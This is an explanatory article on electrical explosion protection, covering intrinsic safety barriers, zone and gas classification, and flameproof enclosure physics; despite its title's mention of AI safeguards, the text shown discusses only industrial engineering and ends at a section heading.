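# Limiting energy or containing the explosion: how electrical explosion protection works, and what it suggests for AI safeguards

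## What an explosion needs and the three ways to stop electrical equipment causing one

Explosion protection is the branch of safety engineering that aims to keep equipment from igniting flammable gas, vapour or dust in the air around it. Oil refineries, chemical works, pharmaceutical plants, food factories and sewage works all need it. Electrical equipment is a particular worry because switches can spark and motors can run hot even when they are working normally.

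In the pump room of a solvent plant, vapour may leak from a worn seal and could form an explosive mixture. The plant cannot run without three electrical devices in that room. A sensor measures the pressure in the pipe and needs only a few thousandths of an ampere. A switch starts and stops the pump, and an arc jumps between its contacts when they part. A motor as big as a small car turns the pump. Each device has to be safe if the mixture forms, but no single method of protection suits all three.

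### Fuel, air and something to light them

An explosion here means a sudden reaction between a fuel and oxygen that releases a lot of energy. R. Stahl's *Essential Explosion Protection*, a handbook from a manufacturer of protected equipment, lists three things that must be present together: a combustible substance, oxygen and an ignition source. HSA's *Concepts Used in ATEX*, a guide from Ireland's workplace safety regulator to terms in the European rules, adds that the fuel and oxygen must be present in certain proportions.

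Those proportions differ greatly from gas to gas. A mixture below the lower explosive limit is too lean to burn, and one above the upper limit is too rich. R. Stahl lists methane as explosive between 4.4% and 17% by volume in air, propane between 1.7% and 10.8%, and hydrogen between 4% and 77%. An over-rich mixture is still dangerous, because a cloud of pure propane spreading across a floor passes through the explosive range as it thins out.

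Even inside that range, the mixture needs something to ignite it, such as a spark or a hot surface. Engineers measure a separate limit for each, and a designer has to respect both. The minimum ignition energy is the smallest amount of energy, for instance from a discharging capacitor, that will ignite the mixture. For hydrogen it is about 10⁻⁵ joules, which a 2-kilowatt kettle draws in five nanoseconds. The ignition temperature is the lowest temperature at which a heated surface may ignite the mixture.

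### Three places to break the chain

The best way to prevent an explosion is to stop an explosive atmosphere from forming, before considering electrical design. R. Stahl's handbook sets out a fixed order of measures that starts with this step, which can mean using a different substance, ventilating the room or adding nitrogen. Measures against ignition come next, and measures that limit the effects of an explosion come last. Even if the pump room has good fans, vapour may still collect at times, and the three devices must then be safe in it.

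The sensor is the easiest to protect because it needs so little power that a designer can keep the energy in its circuit too low to ignite the vapour, even when specified faults occur. This method is called intrinsic safety. Electropedia's *intrinsic safety "i"* (2020), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as restricting electrical energy in the apparatus and its exposed wiring to below the level that can cause ignition by sparking or heating.

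A large motor cannot run on so little power. Its designer can instead keep the vapour away from it with a pressurized enclosure. Clean air flushes the casing before anyone switches on the power, then keeps the pressure inside slightly above the pressure outside. IADC Lexicon's *Pressurization "p"*, which reproduces an IEC definition, describes the technique as guarding against the entry of the outside atmosphere. The motor itself does not have to be weaker or cooler, as long as the clean air keeps flowing.

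That leaves the switch, which will arc because it has to interrupt a heavy current, but it can go in a flameproof enclosure. Vapour may seep into the box and the arc may ignite it, so Electropedia's *flameproof enclosure "d"* (2020) requires the box to withstand the pressure of an internal explosion and prevent the explosion from spreading to the gas outside. The box has gaps, and *Ex Explained #2* (2026), from AEMT, a trade association whose concerns include the repair of such equipment, describes hot gases escaping and cooling on the way out while the enclosure contains the pressure. HSA writes that a flameproof box also prevents the hazardous atmosphere from entering, but this is hard to reconcile with Electropedia's definition, which would not need to mention an internal explosion if gas could not get in.

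The motor could go in a flameproof box too, but its size makes that difficult. A bigger casing can hold more explosive mixture, and AEMT's *Ex Explained #5; Pressurisation (Ex p)* (2026) explains that for large machines a casing strong enough to withstand the explosion becomes heavy, costly and often impractical.

The three methods cannot control every ignition source. HSE's *Hazardous Area Classification and Control of Ignition Sources*, guidance from the British safety regulator, gives the example of a refinery furnace with open burners. If a fuel pipe leaks beside it, the fuel will reach a flame, whatever protection the nearby electrical equipment has. Safety there depends on sound pipework and on detecting and isolating leaks quickly.

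### Capping the energy, or going down a list

A fourth approach, increased safety, is easy to confuse with intrinsic safety because both aim to prevent ignition anywhere. It would suit a junction box in the pump room where the motor's supply cables meet. The box contains terminals and insulation but no contacts that open and close, so in good order it neither sparks nor gets very hot. Its designer can let the full current flow and address the ways a connection might fail. AEMT (2026) mentions larger margins on temperature, on the clearance between conductors and on creepage distance, the distance a stray current would have to travel along the surface of the insulation. Engineer Live's *Exploring explosion protection* points out that gas may enter such an enclosure, so designers must leave out any component that sparks or runs hot in normal use. Non-sparking equipment, for places where gas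 is rare, follows much the same idea to a less demanding standard.

The definitions of the two methods make very different claims. Intrinsic safety keeps energy below a set level, whereas Electropedia's *increased safety "e"* (2020) refers to additional measures that give "increased security against the possibility" of excessive temperatures, arcs and sparks. As long as the energy limit holds, any spark in the sensor's circuit will be too weak to ignite the vapour, wherever it appears and whether or not anybody foresaw it. The junction box always has ample energy to ignite the vapour, so its safety depends on someone having listed the ways that energy could turn into an arc or a hot spot, and having made each of them unlikely enough. If they missed one, there is no further protection against it.

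IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2015), the part of the standard that covers increased safety, has a stricter level called "eb" and a less strict one called "ec". Level "eb" covers windings, lamps and batteries but excludes semiconductors and electrolytic capacitors. According to a draft revision from the Estonian standards publisher, EVS (2024), this is because the expected malfunctions of such parts can themselves produce excessive temperatures, arcs or sparks. Good insulation and generous spacing do little to prevent this. Switches spark even when they are working properly. R. Stahl accordingly states that increased safety alone cannot protect switchgear, and that manufacturers usually combine it with a flameproof enclosure.

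Intrinsic safety's bound holds only for the faults that people have specified, and it covers only electrical energy. A metal casing that throws sparks when struck, or a plastic one that builds up static charge, can ignite gas however feeble the circuit inside. General requirements deal with these hazards. According to IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2026), the current edition of those requirements, they result from an assessment of the ignition sources found with this type of equipment, including hot surfaces, electrical arcs, static discharges and mechanical sparks. IEC expressly leaves out several others, including naked flames, shock waves, hot gases and exothermic chemical reactions. Intrinsically safe equipment therefore still relies on a list of ignition sources. The bound is still very valuable because it replaces the longest and least predictable part of that list, what might go wrong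 in a circuit, with a quantity that engineers can calculate and test.

All these methods are also designed for ordinary air, which IEC takes to mean air at −20 °C to +60 °C and 0.8 to 1.1 bar, with about 21% oxygen. Equipment for other conditions may need further tests, which IEC considers particularly relevant to flameproof enclosures and intrinsic safety. Both depend on measurements of how readily a gas ignites or how far its flame will travel, and those measurements change with pressure and oxygen.

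### How engineers grade places, equipment and gases

Four scales help match a device to the place where it will work. The first grades the place by how often an explosive gas atmosphere is likely to be present and for how long. In Zone 0, one is present continuously, frequently or for long periods. In Zone 1, one is likely to occur occasionally in normal operation. In Zone 2, one is unlikely in normal operation and would last only a short time. No authority has officially adopted figures for the zones, but HSE gives the most common ones: more than 1,000 hours a year for Zone 0, between 10 and 1,000 for Zone 1, and under 10 for Zone 2. The zones don't reflect how severe an explosion would be. Choosing a stricter zone as a precaution is not always wise. HSE describes a proposal to classify an aircraft hangar as Zone 1 although the relevant use of fuel would be rare. The floor needed regular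 sweeping, but it was difficult to find a floor-cleaning machine certified for Zone 1.

Equipment has its own grade, the equipment protection level (EPL). Electropedia's *EPL Ga* (2020) reserves the top grade for equipment that is not a source of ignition in normal operation, during expected malfunctions or during rare ones. Electropedia's *EPL Gb* (2020) sets the same requirement for the next grade but leaves out rare malfunctions. Electropedia's *EPL Gc* (2020) requires safety in normal operation, and the equipment may have some extra protection against regular events such as a lamp failing. Mines have two separate grades. Ma equipment must be safe even if it stays on during a gas leak, while Mb equipment need only be safe until somebody switches it off.

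The zone determines which equipment is suitable because an explosion requires gas and an ignition source at the same place and time. In Zone 2, an explosive atmosphere is present for at most about ten hours a year, so a momentary spark at a random time has at most roughly a 1 in 900 chance of meeting one. In Zone 0 the chance is more than 1 in 9, so a rare fault is much harder to tolerate. These estimates assume that leaks and faults are independent, which would not be true if, for example, a falling beam broke a pipe and a cable together.

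Gas groups rank gases by how demanding they are for equipment. R. Stahl names propane as the typical gas of Group IIA, ethylene of IIB and hydrogen of IIC, the most demanding. Methane in mines has a separate Group I. The ranking is based on two measurements. The first, which matters for flameproof enclosures, is the maximum experimental safe gap (MESG), the widest gap between joint faces 25 mm long that stops an explosion from igniting the gas outside in a standard test. It is above 0.9 mm for IIA and below 0.5 mm for IIC. The second, which matters for intrinsic safety, is the smallest current that ignites the gas divided by the smallest current that ignites methane. This ratio is above 0.8 for IIA and below 0.45 for IIC. Equipment fit for IIC may also be used in IIB and IIA.

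Temperature classes limit how hot the surface of equipment may get. The limits are 450 °C for T1, 300 °C for T2, 200 °C for T3, 135 °C for T4, 100 °C for T5 and 85 °C for T6. The surface must always stay cooler than the ignition temperature of the gas. The label "Ex d e IIC T4 Gb", for example, means that the equipment combines a flameproof enclosure with increased safety, is suitable for gases up to and including the hydrogen group, has no surface above 135 °C, and meets the middle protection level.

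### Why sources sort the methods differently

Sources disagree about how many families of protection there are and what belongs in each. The automation company Beckhoff uses four headings: excluding the explosive atmosphere, preventing sparks, preventing spread and limiting ignition power. AEMT describes flameproof enclosures, increased safety and intrinsic safety as three ways of managing ignition inside an enclosure, and sets pressurization apart because it keeps the gas out. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Type of Protection "Purge and Pressurization"* (2021) likewise bases pressurization on "the principle of segregation". But R. Stahl describes every type of protection, including pressurization, as a way of ensuring "ignition protection".

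Most of this depends on where the writer draws the boundary. Pressurization removes the explosive atmosphere from inside the motor's casing. The pump room still has an explosive atmosphere, and pressurization keeps an ignition source away from it. Both descriptions are correct. Likewise, a flameproof box can have an explosion inside it and still meet a protection level that forbids it to be a source of ignition, because the level concerns the gas outside.

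A few disagreements are more substantial. Beckhoff's list puts powder filling, in which fine grains pack the space around the electrical parts, under "prevention of sparks". R. Stahl says the grains stop a flashover inside the equipment from igniting the atmosphere outside, which is closer to containment. R. Stahl's description seems better, since a flashover is already a spark. The table below classifies each method by what it permits inside the equipment instead of using the family names.

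| Method | What may happen inside | What must never happen |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic safety (Ex i) | Gas may surround the circuit, and the circuit may spark or develop specified faults | A spark or hot part strong enough to ignite the gas |
| Pressurized enclosure (Ex p) | Parts may spark or run hot, depending on the level of protection | Flammable gas reaching live parts that could ignite it |
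| Flameproof enclosure (Ex d) | Gas may enter, ignite and explode | The box bursting, or the explosion igniting the gas outside |
| Increased safety and non-sparking types (Ex e, Ex nA) | Gas may enter, and the circuit may carry ample energy to ignite it | An arc, a spark or an excessive temperature, in the conditions that the level of protection covers |

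## Intrinsic safety: keeping the circuit too weak to ignite the gas

The pressure sensor in the pump room gets its power from a control room where flammable vapour should never collect. Two wires carry a 24-volt supply to the sensor, which reports the pressure by drawing between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA). The sensor's own circuit may be low-power, but its wires lead back to a building with mains electricity. Intrinsic safety therefore has to cover the whole loop: the supply, a barrier that limits the energy passing down the wires, the cable and the sensor. The IEC standard for intrinsic safety also covers the barrier, even when it is well away from the gas, because the safety of the circuit in the gas depends on it.

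### What each part of the loop does

The simplest barrier is a small module in the control room that contains a fuse, some Zener diodes and a resistor. A Zener diode passes hardly any current until the voltage across it reaches a set level, and then it conducts freely. The fuse is in line with the supply wire. After the fuse, the diodes connect the wire to earth, and the resistor sits between the diodes and the sensor cable.

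If a fault in the control room puts 230-volt mains on the 24-volt supply, the diodes start to conduct and divert current to earth, which holds down the voltage on the sensor's side. A moment later the heavy current blows the fuse, which cuts power to the loop. The fuse protects the diodes, which would burn out if they carried that current for long, but it acts far too slowly to stop a spark. In 2024, IEC made a similar distinction for resettable fuses, whose resistance jumps when they get hot. Designers may rely on them to limit heating, but not the current in a spark.

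If a trolley crushes the cable and the two wires touch, the resistor limits the current from the supply, however good the contact. But the cable and the sensor both have some capacitance, so they store charge on the gas side of the resistor, and this charge goes straight into the spark. The designer therefore also has to limit the total capacitance of the cable and sensor.

When a wire breaks, energy stored in magnetic fields drives a spark across the gap. Any coil in the sensor stores such energy while current flows, and the cable itself stores a little. Inductance therefore needs its own limit.

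Plants can use an isolator instead of a Zener barrier. The signal crosses the isolator through a transformer or as light, so no wire runs directly from the control room to the pump room. According to Pepperl+Fuchs' *Intrinsic Safety Type of Protection*, the company's isolators separate the two sides and also limit current and voltage. Without those limits, the power that crosses to the sensor could still make a dangerous spark.

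### The arithmetic for a 28-volt barrier

A common Zener barrier has the rating "28V 300Ω 93mA". According to Eaton's *MTL700 and 700P range of shunt-diode safety barriers* (2017), the manual for a range that includes it, these figures describe the worst that can happen in a fault, and they say nothing about normal working. The 28 volts is the highest voltage at the diodes while the fuse is blowing, and the 300 ohms is the lowest value the resistor can have. Ohm's law then gives the largest current that can flow into a short circuit:

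28 V ÷ 300 Ω = 0.093 A, or 93 mA

The largest power takes one more step. Call the voltage *V*, the barrier's resistance *R* and the resistance of whatever is at the far end *r*. The power reaching the far end is *V*²*r*/(*R* + *r*)². It is zero for a perfect short circuit, because there is no voltage across it, and close to zero for a very high resistance, because hardly any current flows. The peak comes when *r* equals *R*, with half the voltage and half the current:

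*V*²/4*R* = 28² ÷ (4 × 300) = 0.65 W

MTL's *Cable Parameters and Permitted Combinations* (2006), a table from the barrier's maker, gives the same 0.65 watts. For the hydrogen group, IIC, it also lists limits of 0.083 microfarads (µF) of capacitance and 3.05 millihenries (mH) of inductance for the cable and sensor combined.

The barrier must stay within the sensor's own limits. Electro-Sensors' *I.S. Control Drawing* lists these for one transmitter, and the table compares them with the values for the standard barrier and a higher-power model from the same range.

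| | Transmitter accepts up to | MTL728 barrier (28 V, 300 Ω) | MTL728P barrier (28 V, 234 Ω) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 30 V | 28 V | 28 V |
| Current | 100 mA | 93 mA | 119 mA |
| Power | 0.75 W | 0.65 W | 0.83 W |

The transmitter can work with the standard barrier. It cannot work with the higher-power one, which exceeds its limits on both current and power.

The transmitter has an internal capacitance of 0.03 µF, which leaves 0.053 µF for the cable. Installers who don't have the cable's own figures should assume 60 picofarads and 0.2 microhenries per foot, according to a wiring drawing from R. Stahl. With those values, the cable can be up to about 270 metres long. At that length its inductance would be under 0.2 mH, a small fraction of what MTL permits, so capacitance determines the maximum length.

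The calculation is simple, but its inputs can change. As the South African trade site instrumentation.co.za points out, the permitted capacitance comes from a table in the IEC standard and depends on the voltage, not the barrier's design, so every 28-volt barrier has the same limit in Zones 0 and 1 with hydrogen-group gases. That limit used to be 0.130 µF, which would have allowed the same transmitter about 510 metres of cable. Some plants dating from 1995 to 2002 have long cables that met the old limit, and their loops fail the calculation when engineers fit a new isolator, even though the cables and the gas have not changed.

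Circuits with a lot of both capacitance and inductance need a further reduction in the permitted values. In an example from 2026, the IEC accepts a 19-volt source with 0.15 µF and 0.15 mH together, although its table for capacitance alone permits 0.258 µF at that voltage.

### Why no single energy figure sets the limits

These limits allow a circuit to store more than hydrogen's minimum ignition energy, which is about 20 microjoules. A capacitance *C* at voltage *V* stores ½*CV*², so 0.083 µF at 28 volts holds about 33 microjoules. The permitted energy also varies. For the same gas, MTL allows 3 µF with a 10-volt barrier, which comes to 150 microjoules.

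Tests for the minimum ignition energy use a spark gap that makes ignition as easy as possible. But a cable charged to 28 volts or less can only spark between pieces of metal that are practically touching, and the metal absorbs much of the heat. A limit on total energy would also make little sense for the barrier itself, because the barrier supplies power continuously. At 0.65 watts, it delivers 20 microjoules in about 30 microseconds.

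Engineers test circuits with the standard spark test apparatus, in which tungsten wires slide over a slotted cadmium disc inside a chamber of explosive gas, repeatedly making and breaking the circuit. The circuit must pass with a margin, usually a safety factor of 1.5. Testers can apply this margin by using gas mixtures, specified by IEC, that are easier to ignite than the real hazard. For simple circuits, designers can skip the test and use published curves and tables. Near the limit, ignition is partly a matter of chance. For supplies that use semiconductors to limit their output, IEC has a procedure that relates the probability of ignition to the safety factor.

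A certificate from CML, a certification body, gives a safety factor of 1.93 in hydrogen-group gases for two barrier channels that, joined in parallel, supply the same 28 volts and 93 mA. If the factor applies to current, ignition would begin at about 180 mA, and the higher-power barrier in the table above, at 119 mA, would have a factor of just over 1.5. Eaton says that its higher-power barriers for the hydrogen group, which came out in 1992 and 1993, became possible because the British standards body changed its interpretation of the European standard. Some of the older barrier's margin therefore came from the earlier interpretation.

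### Hot surfaces

A circuit too weak to make a dangerous spark can still produce dangerous heat. If all of the 0.65 watts went into one tiny component, its surface might get hot enough to ignite the vapour, especially if it could not lose heat easily. The IEC requires an assessment of every surface that touches the explosive atmosphere. The assessment does not cover the inside of a sealed chip, where the silicon can be much hotter than the plastic around it, because gas cannot get there.

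This assessment depends mainly on the maximum power the barrier can supply. For copper tracks on a circuit board, IEC allows 1.3 watts in temperature class T4, which limits surfaces to 135 °C, if the surroundings are no hotter than 40 °C. The barrier can supply only half that power.

Some heat doesn't come from the circuit. In one kind of gas detector, flammable gas burns on a catalytic element and heats it further. Limiting the electrical supply does not limit this reaction. The IEC tells assessors to include the reaction's heat, but for hydrogen and the other Group IIC gases, its intrinsic safety standard does not cover the protection of these elements.

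### Which faults count

Intrinsic safety has three levels. According to Pepperl+Fuchs' *Types of Protection for Electrical Apparatus*, "ia" equipment is safe with two independent faults, "ib" equipment with one, and "ic" equipment in normal operation. Level "ia" is the one for places where gas is always present.

A component's failure is one of the counted faults only if the component meets the standard's rules on rating and construction. Otherwise, the assessor assumes that it fails in the worst possible way and applies the counted faults as well. The 2023 edition of the IEC standard tightened this rule for resistors, so that only the failure of a film, wire-wound or printed resistor can be a counted fault.

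Assessors also do not have to consider some pairs of faults. A Zener barrier at level "ia" may have only two parallel diode paths to earth. If both failed open, nothing would limit the voltage. But the IEC treats such a pair as infallible in this respect, and assessors apply counted faults to only one path. In return, the standard includes routine tests for the diodes in these barriers. "Safe with two faults" therefore covers only faults that the standard treats as credible.

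Another 2024 IEC ruling covers digital potentiometers, which are chips that work as adjustable resistors. Designers cannot rely on one to keep an "ia" or "ib" circuit safe if it reads its resistance value from memory when it starts up. They can rely on a similar chip if the manufacturer fixes the value permanently, for example by laser trimming, and the user cannot change it.

Committees are still revising rules like these. *Navigating the Transition from IEC 60079-11 Ed.6 to Ed.7* (2025), a note from the testing and certification company SGS, calls the 2023 edition a major reworking, and IEC had issued six interpretation sheets on it by July 2026. Laboratories can measure how much current ignites hydrogen, but the choice of which faults to assume depends more on judgement.

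### How a loop loses its protection

The energy limit covers a spark anywhere in the pump-room loop, so the loop's designer needs a complete account of every source and store of energy that could be connected to it. Most ways to defeat intrinsic safety make that account wrong.

Eaton's manual has an 18-point checklist for barrier installations and recommends that someone other than the installer go through it after any work. Some mistakes are obvious at once, such as connecting the supply to a standard barrier the wrong way round, which blows the fuse and stops the sensor working, but the more worrying ones leave the sensor working normally.

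Fitting the wrong barrier is one of these. Eaton's higher-power models are mechanically identical to the standard ones and have similar model numbers, so a technician could easily fit an MTL728P instead of an MTL728. The transmitter in the earlier example would be outside its approved limits. That might not cause an ignition, but nobody would have shown that the combination was safe. The MTL729P would be worse, because it can deliver 171 mA and is only for gases that are harder to ignite than hydrogen. If hydrogen ignites at about 180 mA, as CML's figures suggest, there would be almost no margin.

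A Zener barrier also needs a good connection to earth because its diodes send fault current there. Eaton sets a maximum of 1 ohm for the earth conductor and recommends aiming for 0.1 ohm. Even at 1 ohm, a fault current of 10 amperes raises the barrier's earth bar 10 volts above its surroundings. If the conductor comes off, the bar can rise towards mains voltage during a fault. The sensor's return wire may connect directly to that bar, with no resistor in between, so a spark from this wire to the pump's casing could be far stronger than expected from the barrier's rating. The diodes carry almost no current in normal operation, so the loss of the earth connection may not affect the sensor's readings. Eaton advises fitting two earth conductors, which lets technicians measure the resistance around the pair without disconnecting anything. A suitable isolator avoids this dependence on earth.

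A barrier limits only the energy that passes through it. An unapproved device connected on the gas side can store that energy and release it all at once. A 1,000 µF capacitor, an ordinary size in power supplies, would charge through the barrier in a second or two at a harmless current. It would then hold about 0.4 joules, some 12,000 times what the permitted capacitance can store. Eaton requires independent certification for energy-storing devices in the hazardous area, but not for simple devices such as switches, thermocouples and LEDs.

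A battery is worse still, because it is its own power source and the barrier doesn't control it. IEC bars cells that explode or catch fire in a short-circuit test from "ia" and "ib" equipment. Since 2023, it has also required designers to consider the spark risk even from single lithium cells below 4.5 volts if their short-circuit current is high.

Mains current can enter the loop beyond the barrier if the sensor's cable shares a duct with a mains cable and the insulation between them wears through. Installers therefore keep the two kinds of cable apart. Pepperl+Fuchs gives 50 millimetres as an example of the distance between intrinsically safe terminals and other terminals.

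Two intrinsically safe circuits can be dangerous when connected to each other. CML's certificate also covers a barrier with two stronger channels. Each delivers up to 150 mA at 22 volts, with a safety factor of 2.24 in hydrogen-group gases. Connected in parallel, they could deliver 300 mA, and the safety factor would fall to about 1.1. The certificate does not permit that combination in those gases. An inspector who checked the circuits one at a time would miss the danger because each is safe by itself.

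### Live work and the power ceiling

Disconnecting a live wire makes a spark, but in an intrinsically safe circuit that spark must be too weak to ignite the gas. A technician can therefore open the sensor's terminals, find a fault or swap the sensor for an equivalent one while the power is on and vapour may be present, without shutting down the plant. Pepperl+Fuchs says that no other type of protection allows this, although it says in its own brochure that a similar method for optical equipment lets people exchange components during operation. Eaton also lists maintenance and calibration without further precautions among the uses of its barriers.

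This freedom does not extend to every tool. An insulation test may apply 500 volts between a circuit and earth, and Eaton permits such tests only when the area is free of gas. The test instrument is an energy source that the loop's designer did not allow for.

Intrinsic safety limits the power available to a device. In normal use, the sensor gets less than the full 0.65 watts. At 20 mA, a barrier with an end-to-end resistance of 340 ohms takes nearly 7 of the supply's 24 volts, which leaves about a third of a watt for the cable and the sensor. That is plenty for many instruments, and Pepperl+Fuchs notes that manufacturers can even make intrinsically safe smartphones and tablets.

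Barriers that supply more power come with tighter restrictions. The MTL729P supplies 1.19 watts but cannot be used in hydrogen. The largest figure in MTL's table is 3.27 watts, for two barriers together at low voltages, but that combination permits only 0.013 mH of inductance, less than a two-hundredth of what the standard 28-volt barrier allows. A 65-kilowatt pump motor would need about 20,000 times as much power as that pair can supply.

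## Flameproof enclosures: letting the gas explode inside a box

The switch that starts the pump motor carries far more current than an intrinsic safety barrier could supply, so its designer puts it in a flameproof enclosure, a thick-walled metal box with a bolted cover.

### From the spark to the jet outside

The box is not airtight. The cover meets the body along flat machined faces called flanges, with a narrow gap between them. Air moves in and out through this gap as the box warms and cools, so if vapour lingers around the pump, some will get inside.

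When an operator stops the pump, the arc between the switch's contacts ignites the mixture and a flame spreads outwards. The burnt gas is hotter than 2,000 °C and has no room to expand, so the pressure rises to eight or nine times atmospheric pressure, typically in less than a tenth of a second. This pushes unburnt mixture out through the gap, followed by burnt gas once the flame reaches the joint. The burnt gas passes between the flanges in a thin sheet, loses heat to the metal and comes out as a jet, which mixes with the vapour in the pump room. If the joint is good, the jet cools without igniting the vapour.

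When hydrogen explodes in a very small enclosure, hot gas gets out almost at once. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, tests explosion-protected equipment. In a paper in its *Proceedings of the 14th International Symposium on Hazards, Prevention and Mitigation of Industrial Explosions* (2022), Victor Hugo Padron Herrera describes filming a hydrogen explosion in a cavity of about 0.09 cubic centimetres, modelled on the housing of a single LED. Hot gas appeared outside 0.17 milliseconds after the spark. The gap in that test was wide enough to let the explosion out, and flame spread through the surrounding gas over the next few milliseconds. A valve could not have closed in time, so the protection has to come from the shape of the metal.

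IEC has one test for the strength of the box and another for whether an explosion inside can ignite gas outside through the joints, and the two tests use different mixtures. Padron Herrera gives 31% hydrogen in air for measuring the highest pressure, but 27.5% for testing the joints. The difference is larger for acetylene, with 14% for the pressure test and 7.5% for the joints.

The two dangers can also occur at different times. Phillips's *Theory of Suppression of Explosions by Narrow Gaps* (1972), a study from the British government's mine safety laboratory, describes methane explosions that started close to the opening of a test vessel. The gas outside caught fire while the pressure inside was still below 0.1 atmospheres, long before the walls came under any real strain.

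### Strength: the pressure on the walls and the cover

To test a box's strength, a laboratory first explodes gas in a sample and records the highest pressure, which becomes the reference pressure for that design. R. Stahl's *Static and dynamic material stresses acting on Ex "d" enclosures* describes two ways to then test the sample at a higher pressure. In the static test, the laboratory usually fills the box with water and keeps it under pressure for at least 10 seconds. In the dynamic test, it sets off a stronger explosion inside, for instance by compressing the mixture beforehand, to reach 1.5 times the reference pressure. The box passes if the test does not damage or permanently deform it or its joints.

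The static result also determines how closely the factory must check the boxes it later makes. If the sample withstands four times the reference pressure, the factory doesn't need to pressure-test any of them. If it withstands three times, the factory tests batches. Below that, every box has to pass a test at 1.5 times the reference pressure.

These pressures produce large forces. Suppose that the cover of the switch's box measures 0.4 by 0.3 metres and the reference pressure is 8 bar, or 800,000 newtons per square metre. The force on the cover is then:

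800,000 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 96,000 N, or 96 kN

This force is about the weight of ten tonnes. Spread over 16 bolts, it averages 6 kN per bolt, or 9 kN at 1.5 times the reference pressure. The bolts halfway along the cover's longer sides carry the most, because a flat cover bulges in the middle.

A cover that lifts slightly without breaking is still dangerous, because the safety of the joint depends on a gap of a fraction of a millimetre. Test apparatus has had this problem too. Phillips, in *A Comparison of 'Standard' Methods for the Determination of Maximum Experimental Safe Gap* (1987), explains that clamps on an early British test vessel distorted under load, and the explosion forced the flanges apart. The researchers recorded the gap they had set, but the explosion had passed through a wider one, so some of their figures for the safe gap were too small. They later repeated all but one of the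 doubtful measurements in a stiffer vessel.

Flat flanges are especially restricted for Group IIC, the most demanding gases. Padron Herrera calls the historical reason unclear but suggests it may be that explosions of these gases can push the cover and body apart beyond the safe limit.

Cold weather increases the load. At −40 °C, air at normal pressure is about a quarter denser than at 20 °C, so the box holds about a quarter more fuel and oxygen. The 8 bar in the example would rise to roughly 10 bar, and the force on the cover to about 120 kN. Laboratories can simulate the cold by compressing the mixture before they ignite it.

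Boxes that can take such forces are heavy. A typical two-litre aluminium enclosure weighs about four kilograms, according to Herbst and colleagues in another paper in the PTB volume. They are trying to make lighter ones by building in a porous element that lets gas out and absorbs its heat on the way. In their tests, such elements could halve the reference pressure. Wire mesh worked, but a packing of small balls sometimes let the ignition through along with the gas.

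### Pressure piling between connected compartments

The switch's box might have a second compartment for the cable terminals, with a hole between the two for wires. An arc ignites the gas in the switch compartment. The burning gas expands and pushes unburnt gas through the hole, so the gas in the terminal compartment is already under pressure when the flame arrives.

An explosion in a closed space multiplies the starting pressure. If a mixture at 1 bar reaches 9 bar, measured from a vacuum, the same mixture at 2 bar could reach about 18 bar, and the force on the cover would roughly double. Engineers call this effect pressure piling. The actual pressure would be somewhat lower, because compression has already warmed the gas and some of it flows back through the hole.

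According to R. Stahl, pressure piling can make the pressure rise several times faster and several times higher than in a simple box. It can also make the box vibrate. Components inside a single compartment can cause pressure piling by dividing up the space, so the layout matters as well as the size. If a workshop adds a large component to an approved box, the reference pressure measured on the original sample may no longer apply.

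With pressure piling, an explosion may also stress a box more than a water test at the same peak pressure. IEC's standard allows laboratories to treat the static (water) and dynamic (explosion) tests as equivalent. R. Stahl and PTB checked this with strain gauges, which measure how much a surface stretches. In simple enclosures, explosions stretched 8-millimetre structural steel about as much as water did at the same pressure. When pressure piling occurred, the explosions stretched it more, and the difference was even clearer in aluminium. R. Stahl's article concludes that the two tests are not always equivalent, but that it is not yet clear how the standard should change.

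Manufacturers generally deal with this uncertainty by making boxes stronger than necessary, which uses more metal. R. Stahl's *A glimpse at the ongoing development of standards* describes a joint project called NEXdGEN, in which PTB is leading tests of what affects the stress in the material and R. Stahl is repeating the measurements in its own laboratory. They intend the results to go into the next version of the standard. Strain matters for the joints as well as the walls, since metal that stretches near a flange can change the gap.

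Laboratories also need to agree on the reference pressure, because the overpressure tests depend on it. PTB's *Test rounds* describes a 2017 comparison in which laboratories measured this pressure on matching samples. Each sample had two cylindrical compartments of different lengths and an orifice, a shape prone to pressure piling.

### Why the gas outside does not ignite

The metal cools the flame and puts it out if the gap is narrower than the quenching distance, the smallest width through which a flame can travel. But the gas that comes out the other side may still be hot enough to start a new flame. Phillips cites an experiment in which an explosion of nitric oxide and hydrogen ignited methane through a hole 0.8 millimetres across, much too small for a methane flame to pass through. For common hydrocarbons, the safe gap is only about half the quenching distance.

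What happens to the jet after it leaves the joint is therefore just as important. The jet draws in cold gas from its surroundings. This gas dilutes and cools the jet, but it also contains fuel and oxygen, and when it burns it heats the jet up again. The outcome depends on which effect is faster. In a simplified form, the energy balance is:

d*θ*/d*t* = *q* − *θ* × (1/*m*)(d*m*/d*t*)

Here *θ* is how much hotter the jet is than the gas around it, *m* is the mass of the jet and *q* is the rate at which burning would raise its temperature. The last term is the cooling from mixing, which is fastest when the jet is gaining mass quickly relative to the mass it already has.

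The heating rate *q* starts at zero, because the jet is burnt gas with no fuel left. It rises as fuel mixes in, but falls back almost to zero if the jet gets too cool for the reaction to continue. Phillips solved the equations by computer and found that the jet's temperature always either climbed to that of a full flame, which means that the gas outside had ignited, or fell to that of the surroundings.

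A narrow gap helps in both stages. The gas is closer to the metal and loses more heat on the way out, and the thinner jet mixes faster once it is outside. Longer flanges also remove more heat. Phillips's equations correctly predicted how the safe gap changes with flange length, for flanges from 3 to 75 millimetres long.

A little extra cooling by the metal allows a much larger opening. Phillips describes a flame trap made from crimped metal ribbon, 12.5 millimetres across, with many small channels. It stopped explosions as well as a single hole 1.25 millimetres across and equally long, although its face had a hundred times the area. Each channel was roughly equivalent to a hole 0.75 millimetres across, about 40% narrower than the single hole. Herbst and colleagues' wire mesh likewise gives the gas a large opening without creating a large risk of igniting the gas outside.

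Some of the gas that the jet draws in may burn close to the gap until further mixing puts the flame out, so a flash outside the box does not necessarily mean that the joint has failed. Phillips photographed jets after adjusting the oxygen so that they ignited the gas outside about half the time. When they did, a flame front first appeared about 50 millimetres from the opening. The protection therefore depends partly on the space in front of the joint, where an object could interfere with the mixing.

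The jet is most dangerous at an intermediate speed, because slow gas spends longer between the flanges and loses more heat, while fast gas mixes more vigorously outside. When methane ignites near the joint of an eight-litre vessel, the jet leaves at about 20 metres per second, yet it can ignite the gas outside through a narrower gap than the much faster jet from an explosion that starts in the centre. With hydrogen, the jet reaches the speed of sound and the safe gap is the same wherever the explosion starts.

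### Measuring the safe gap

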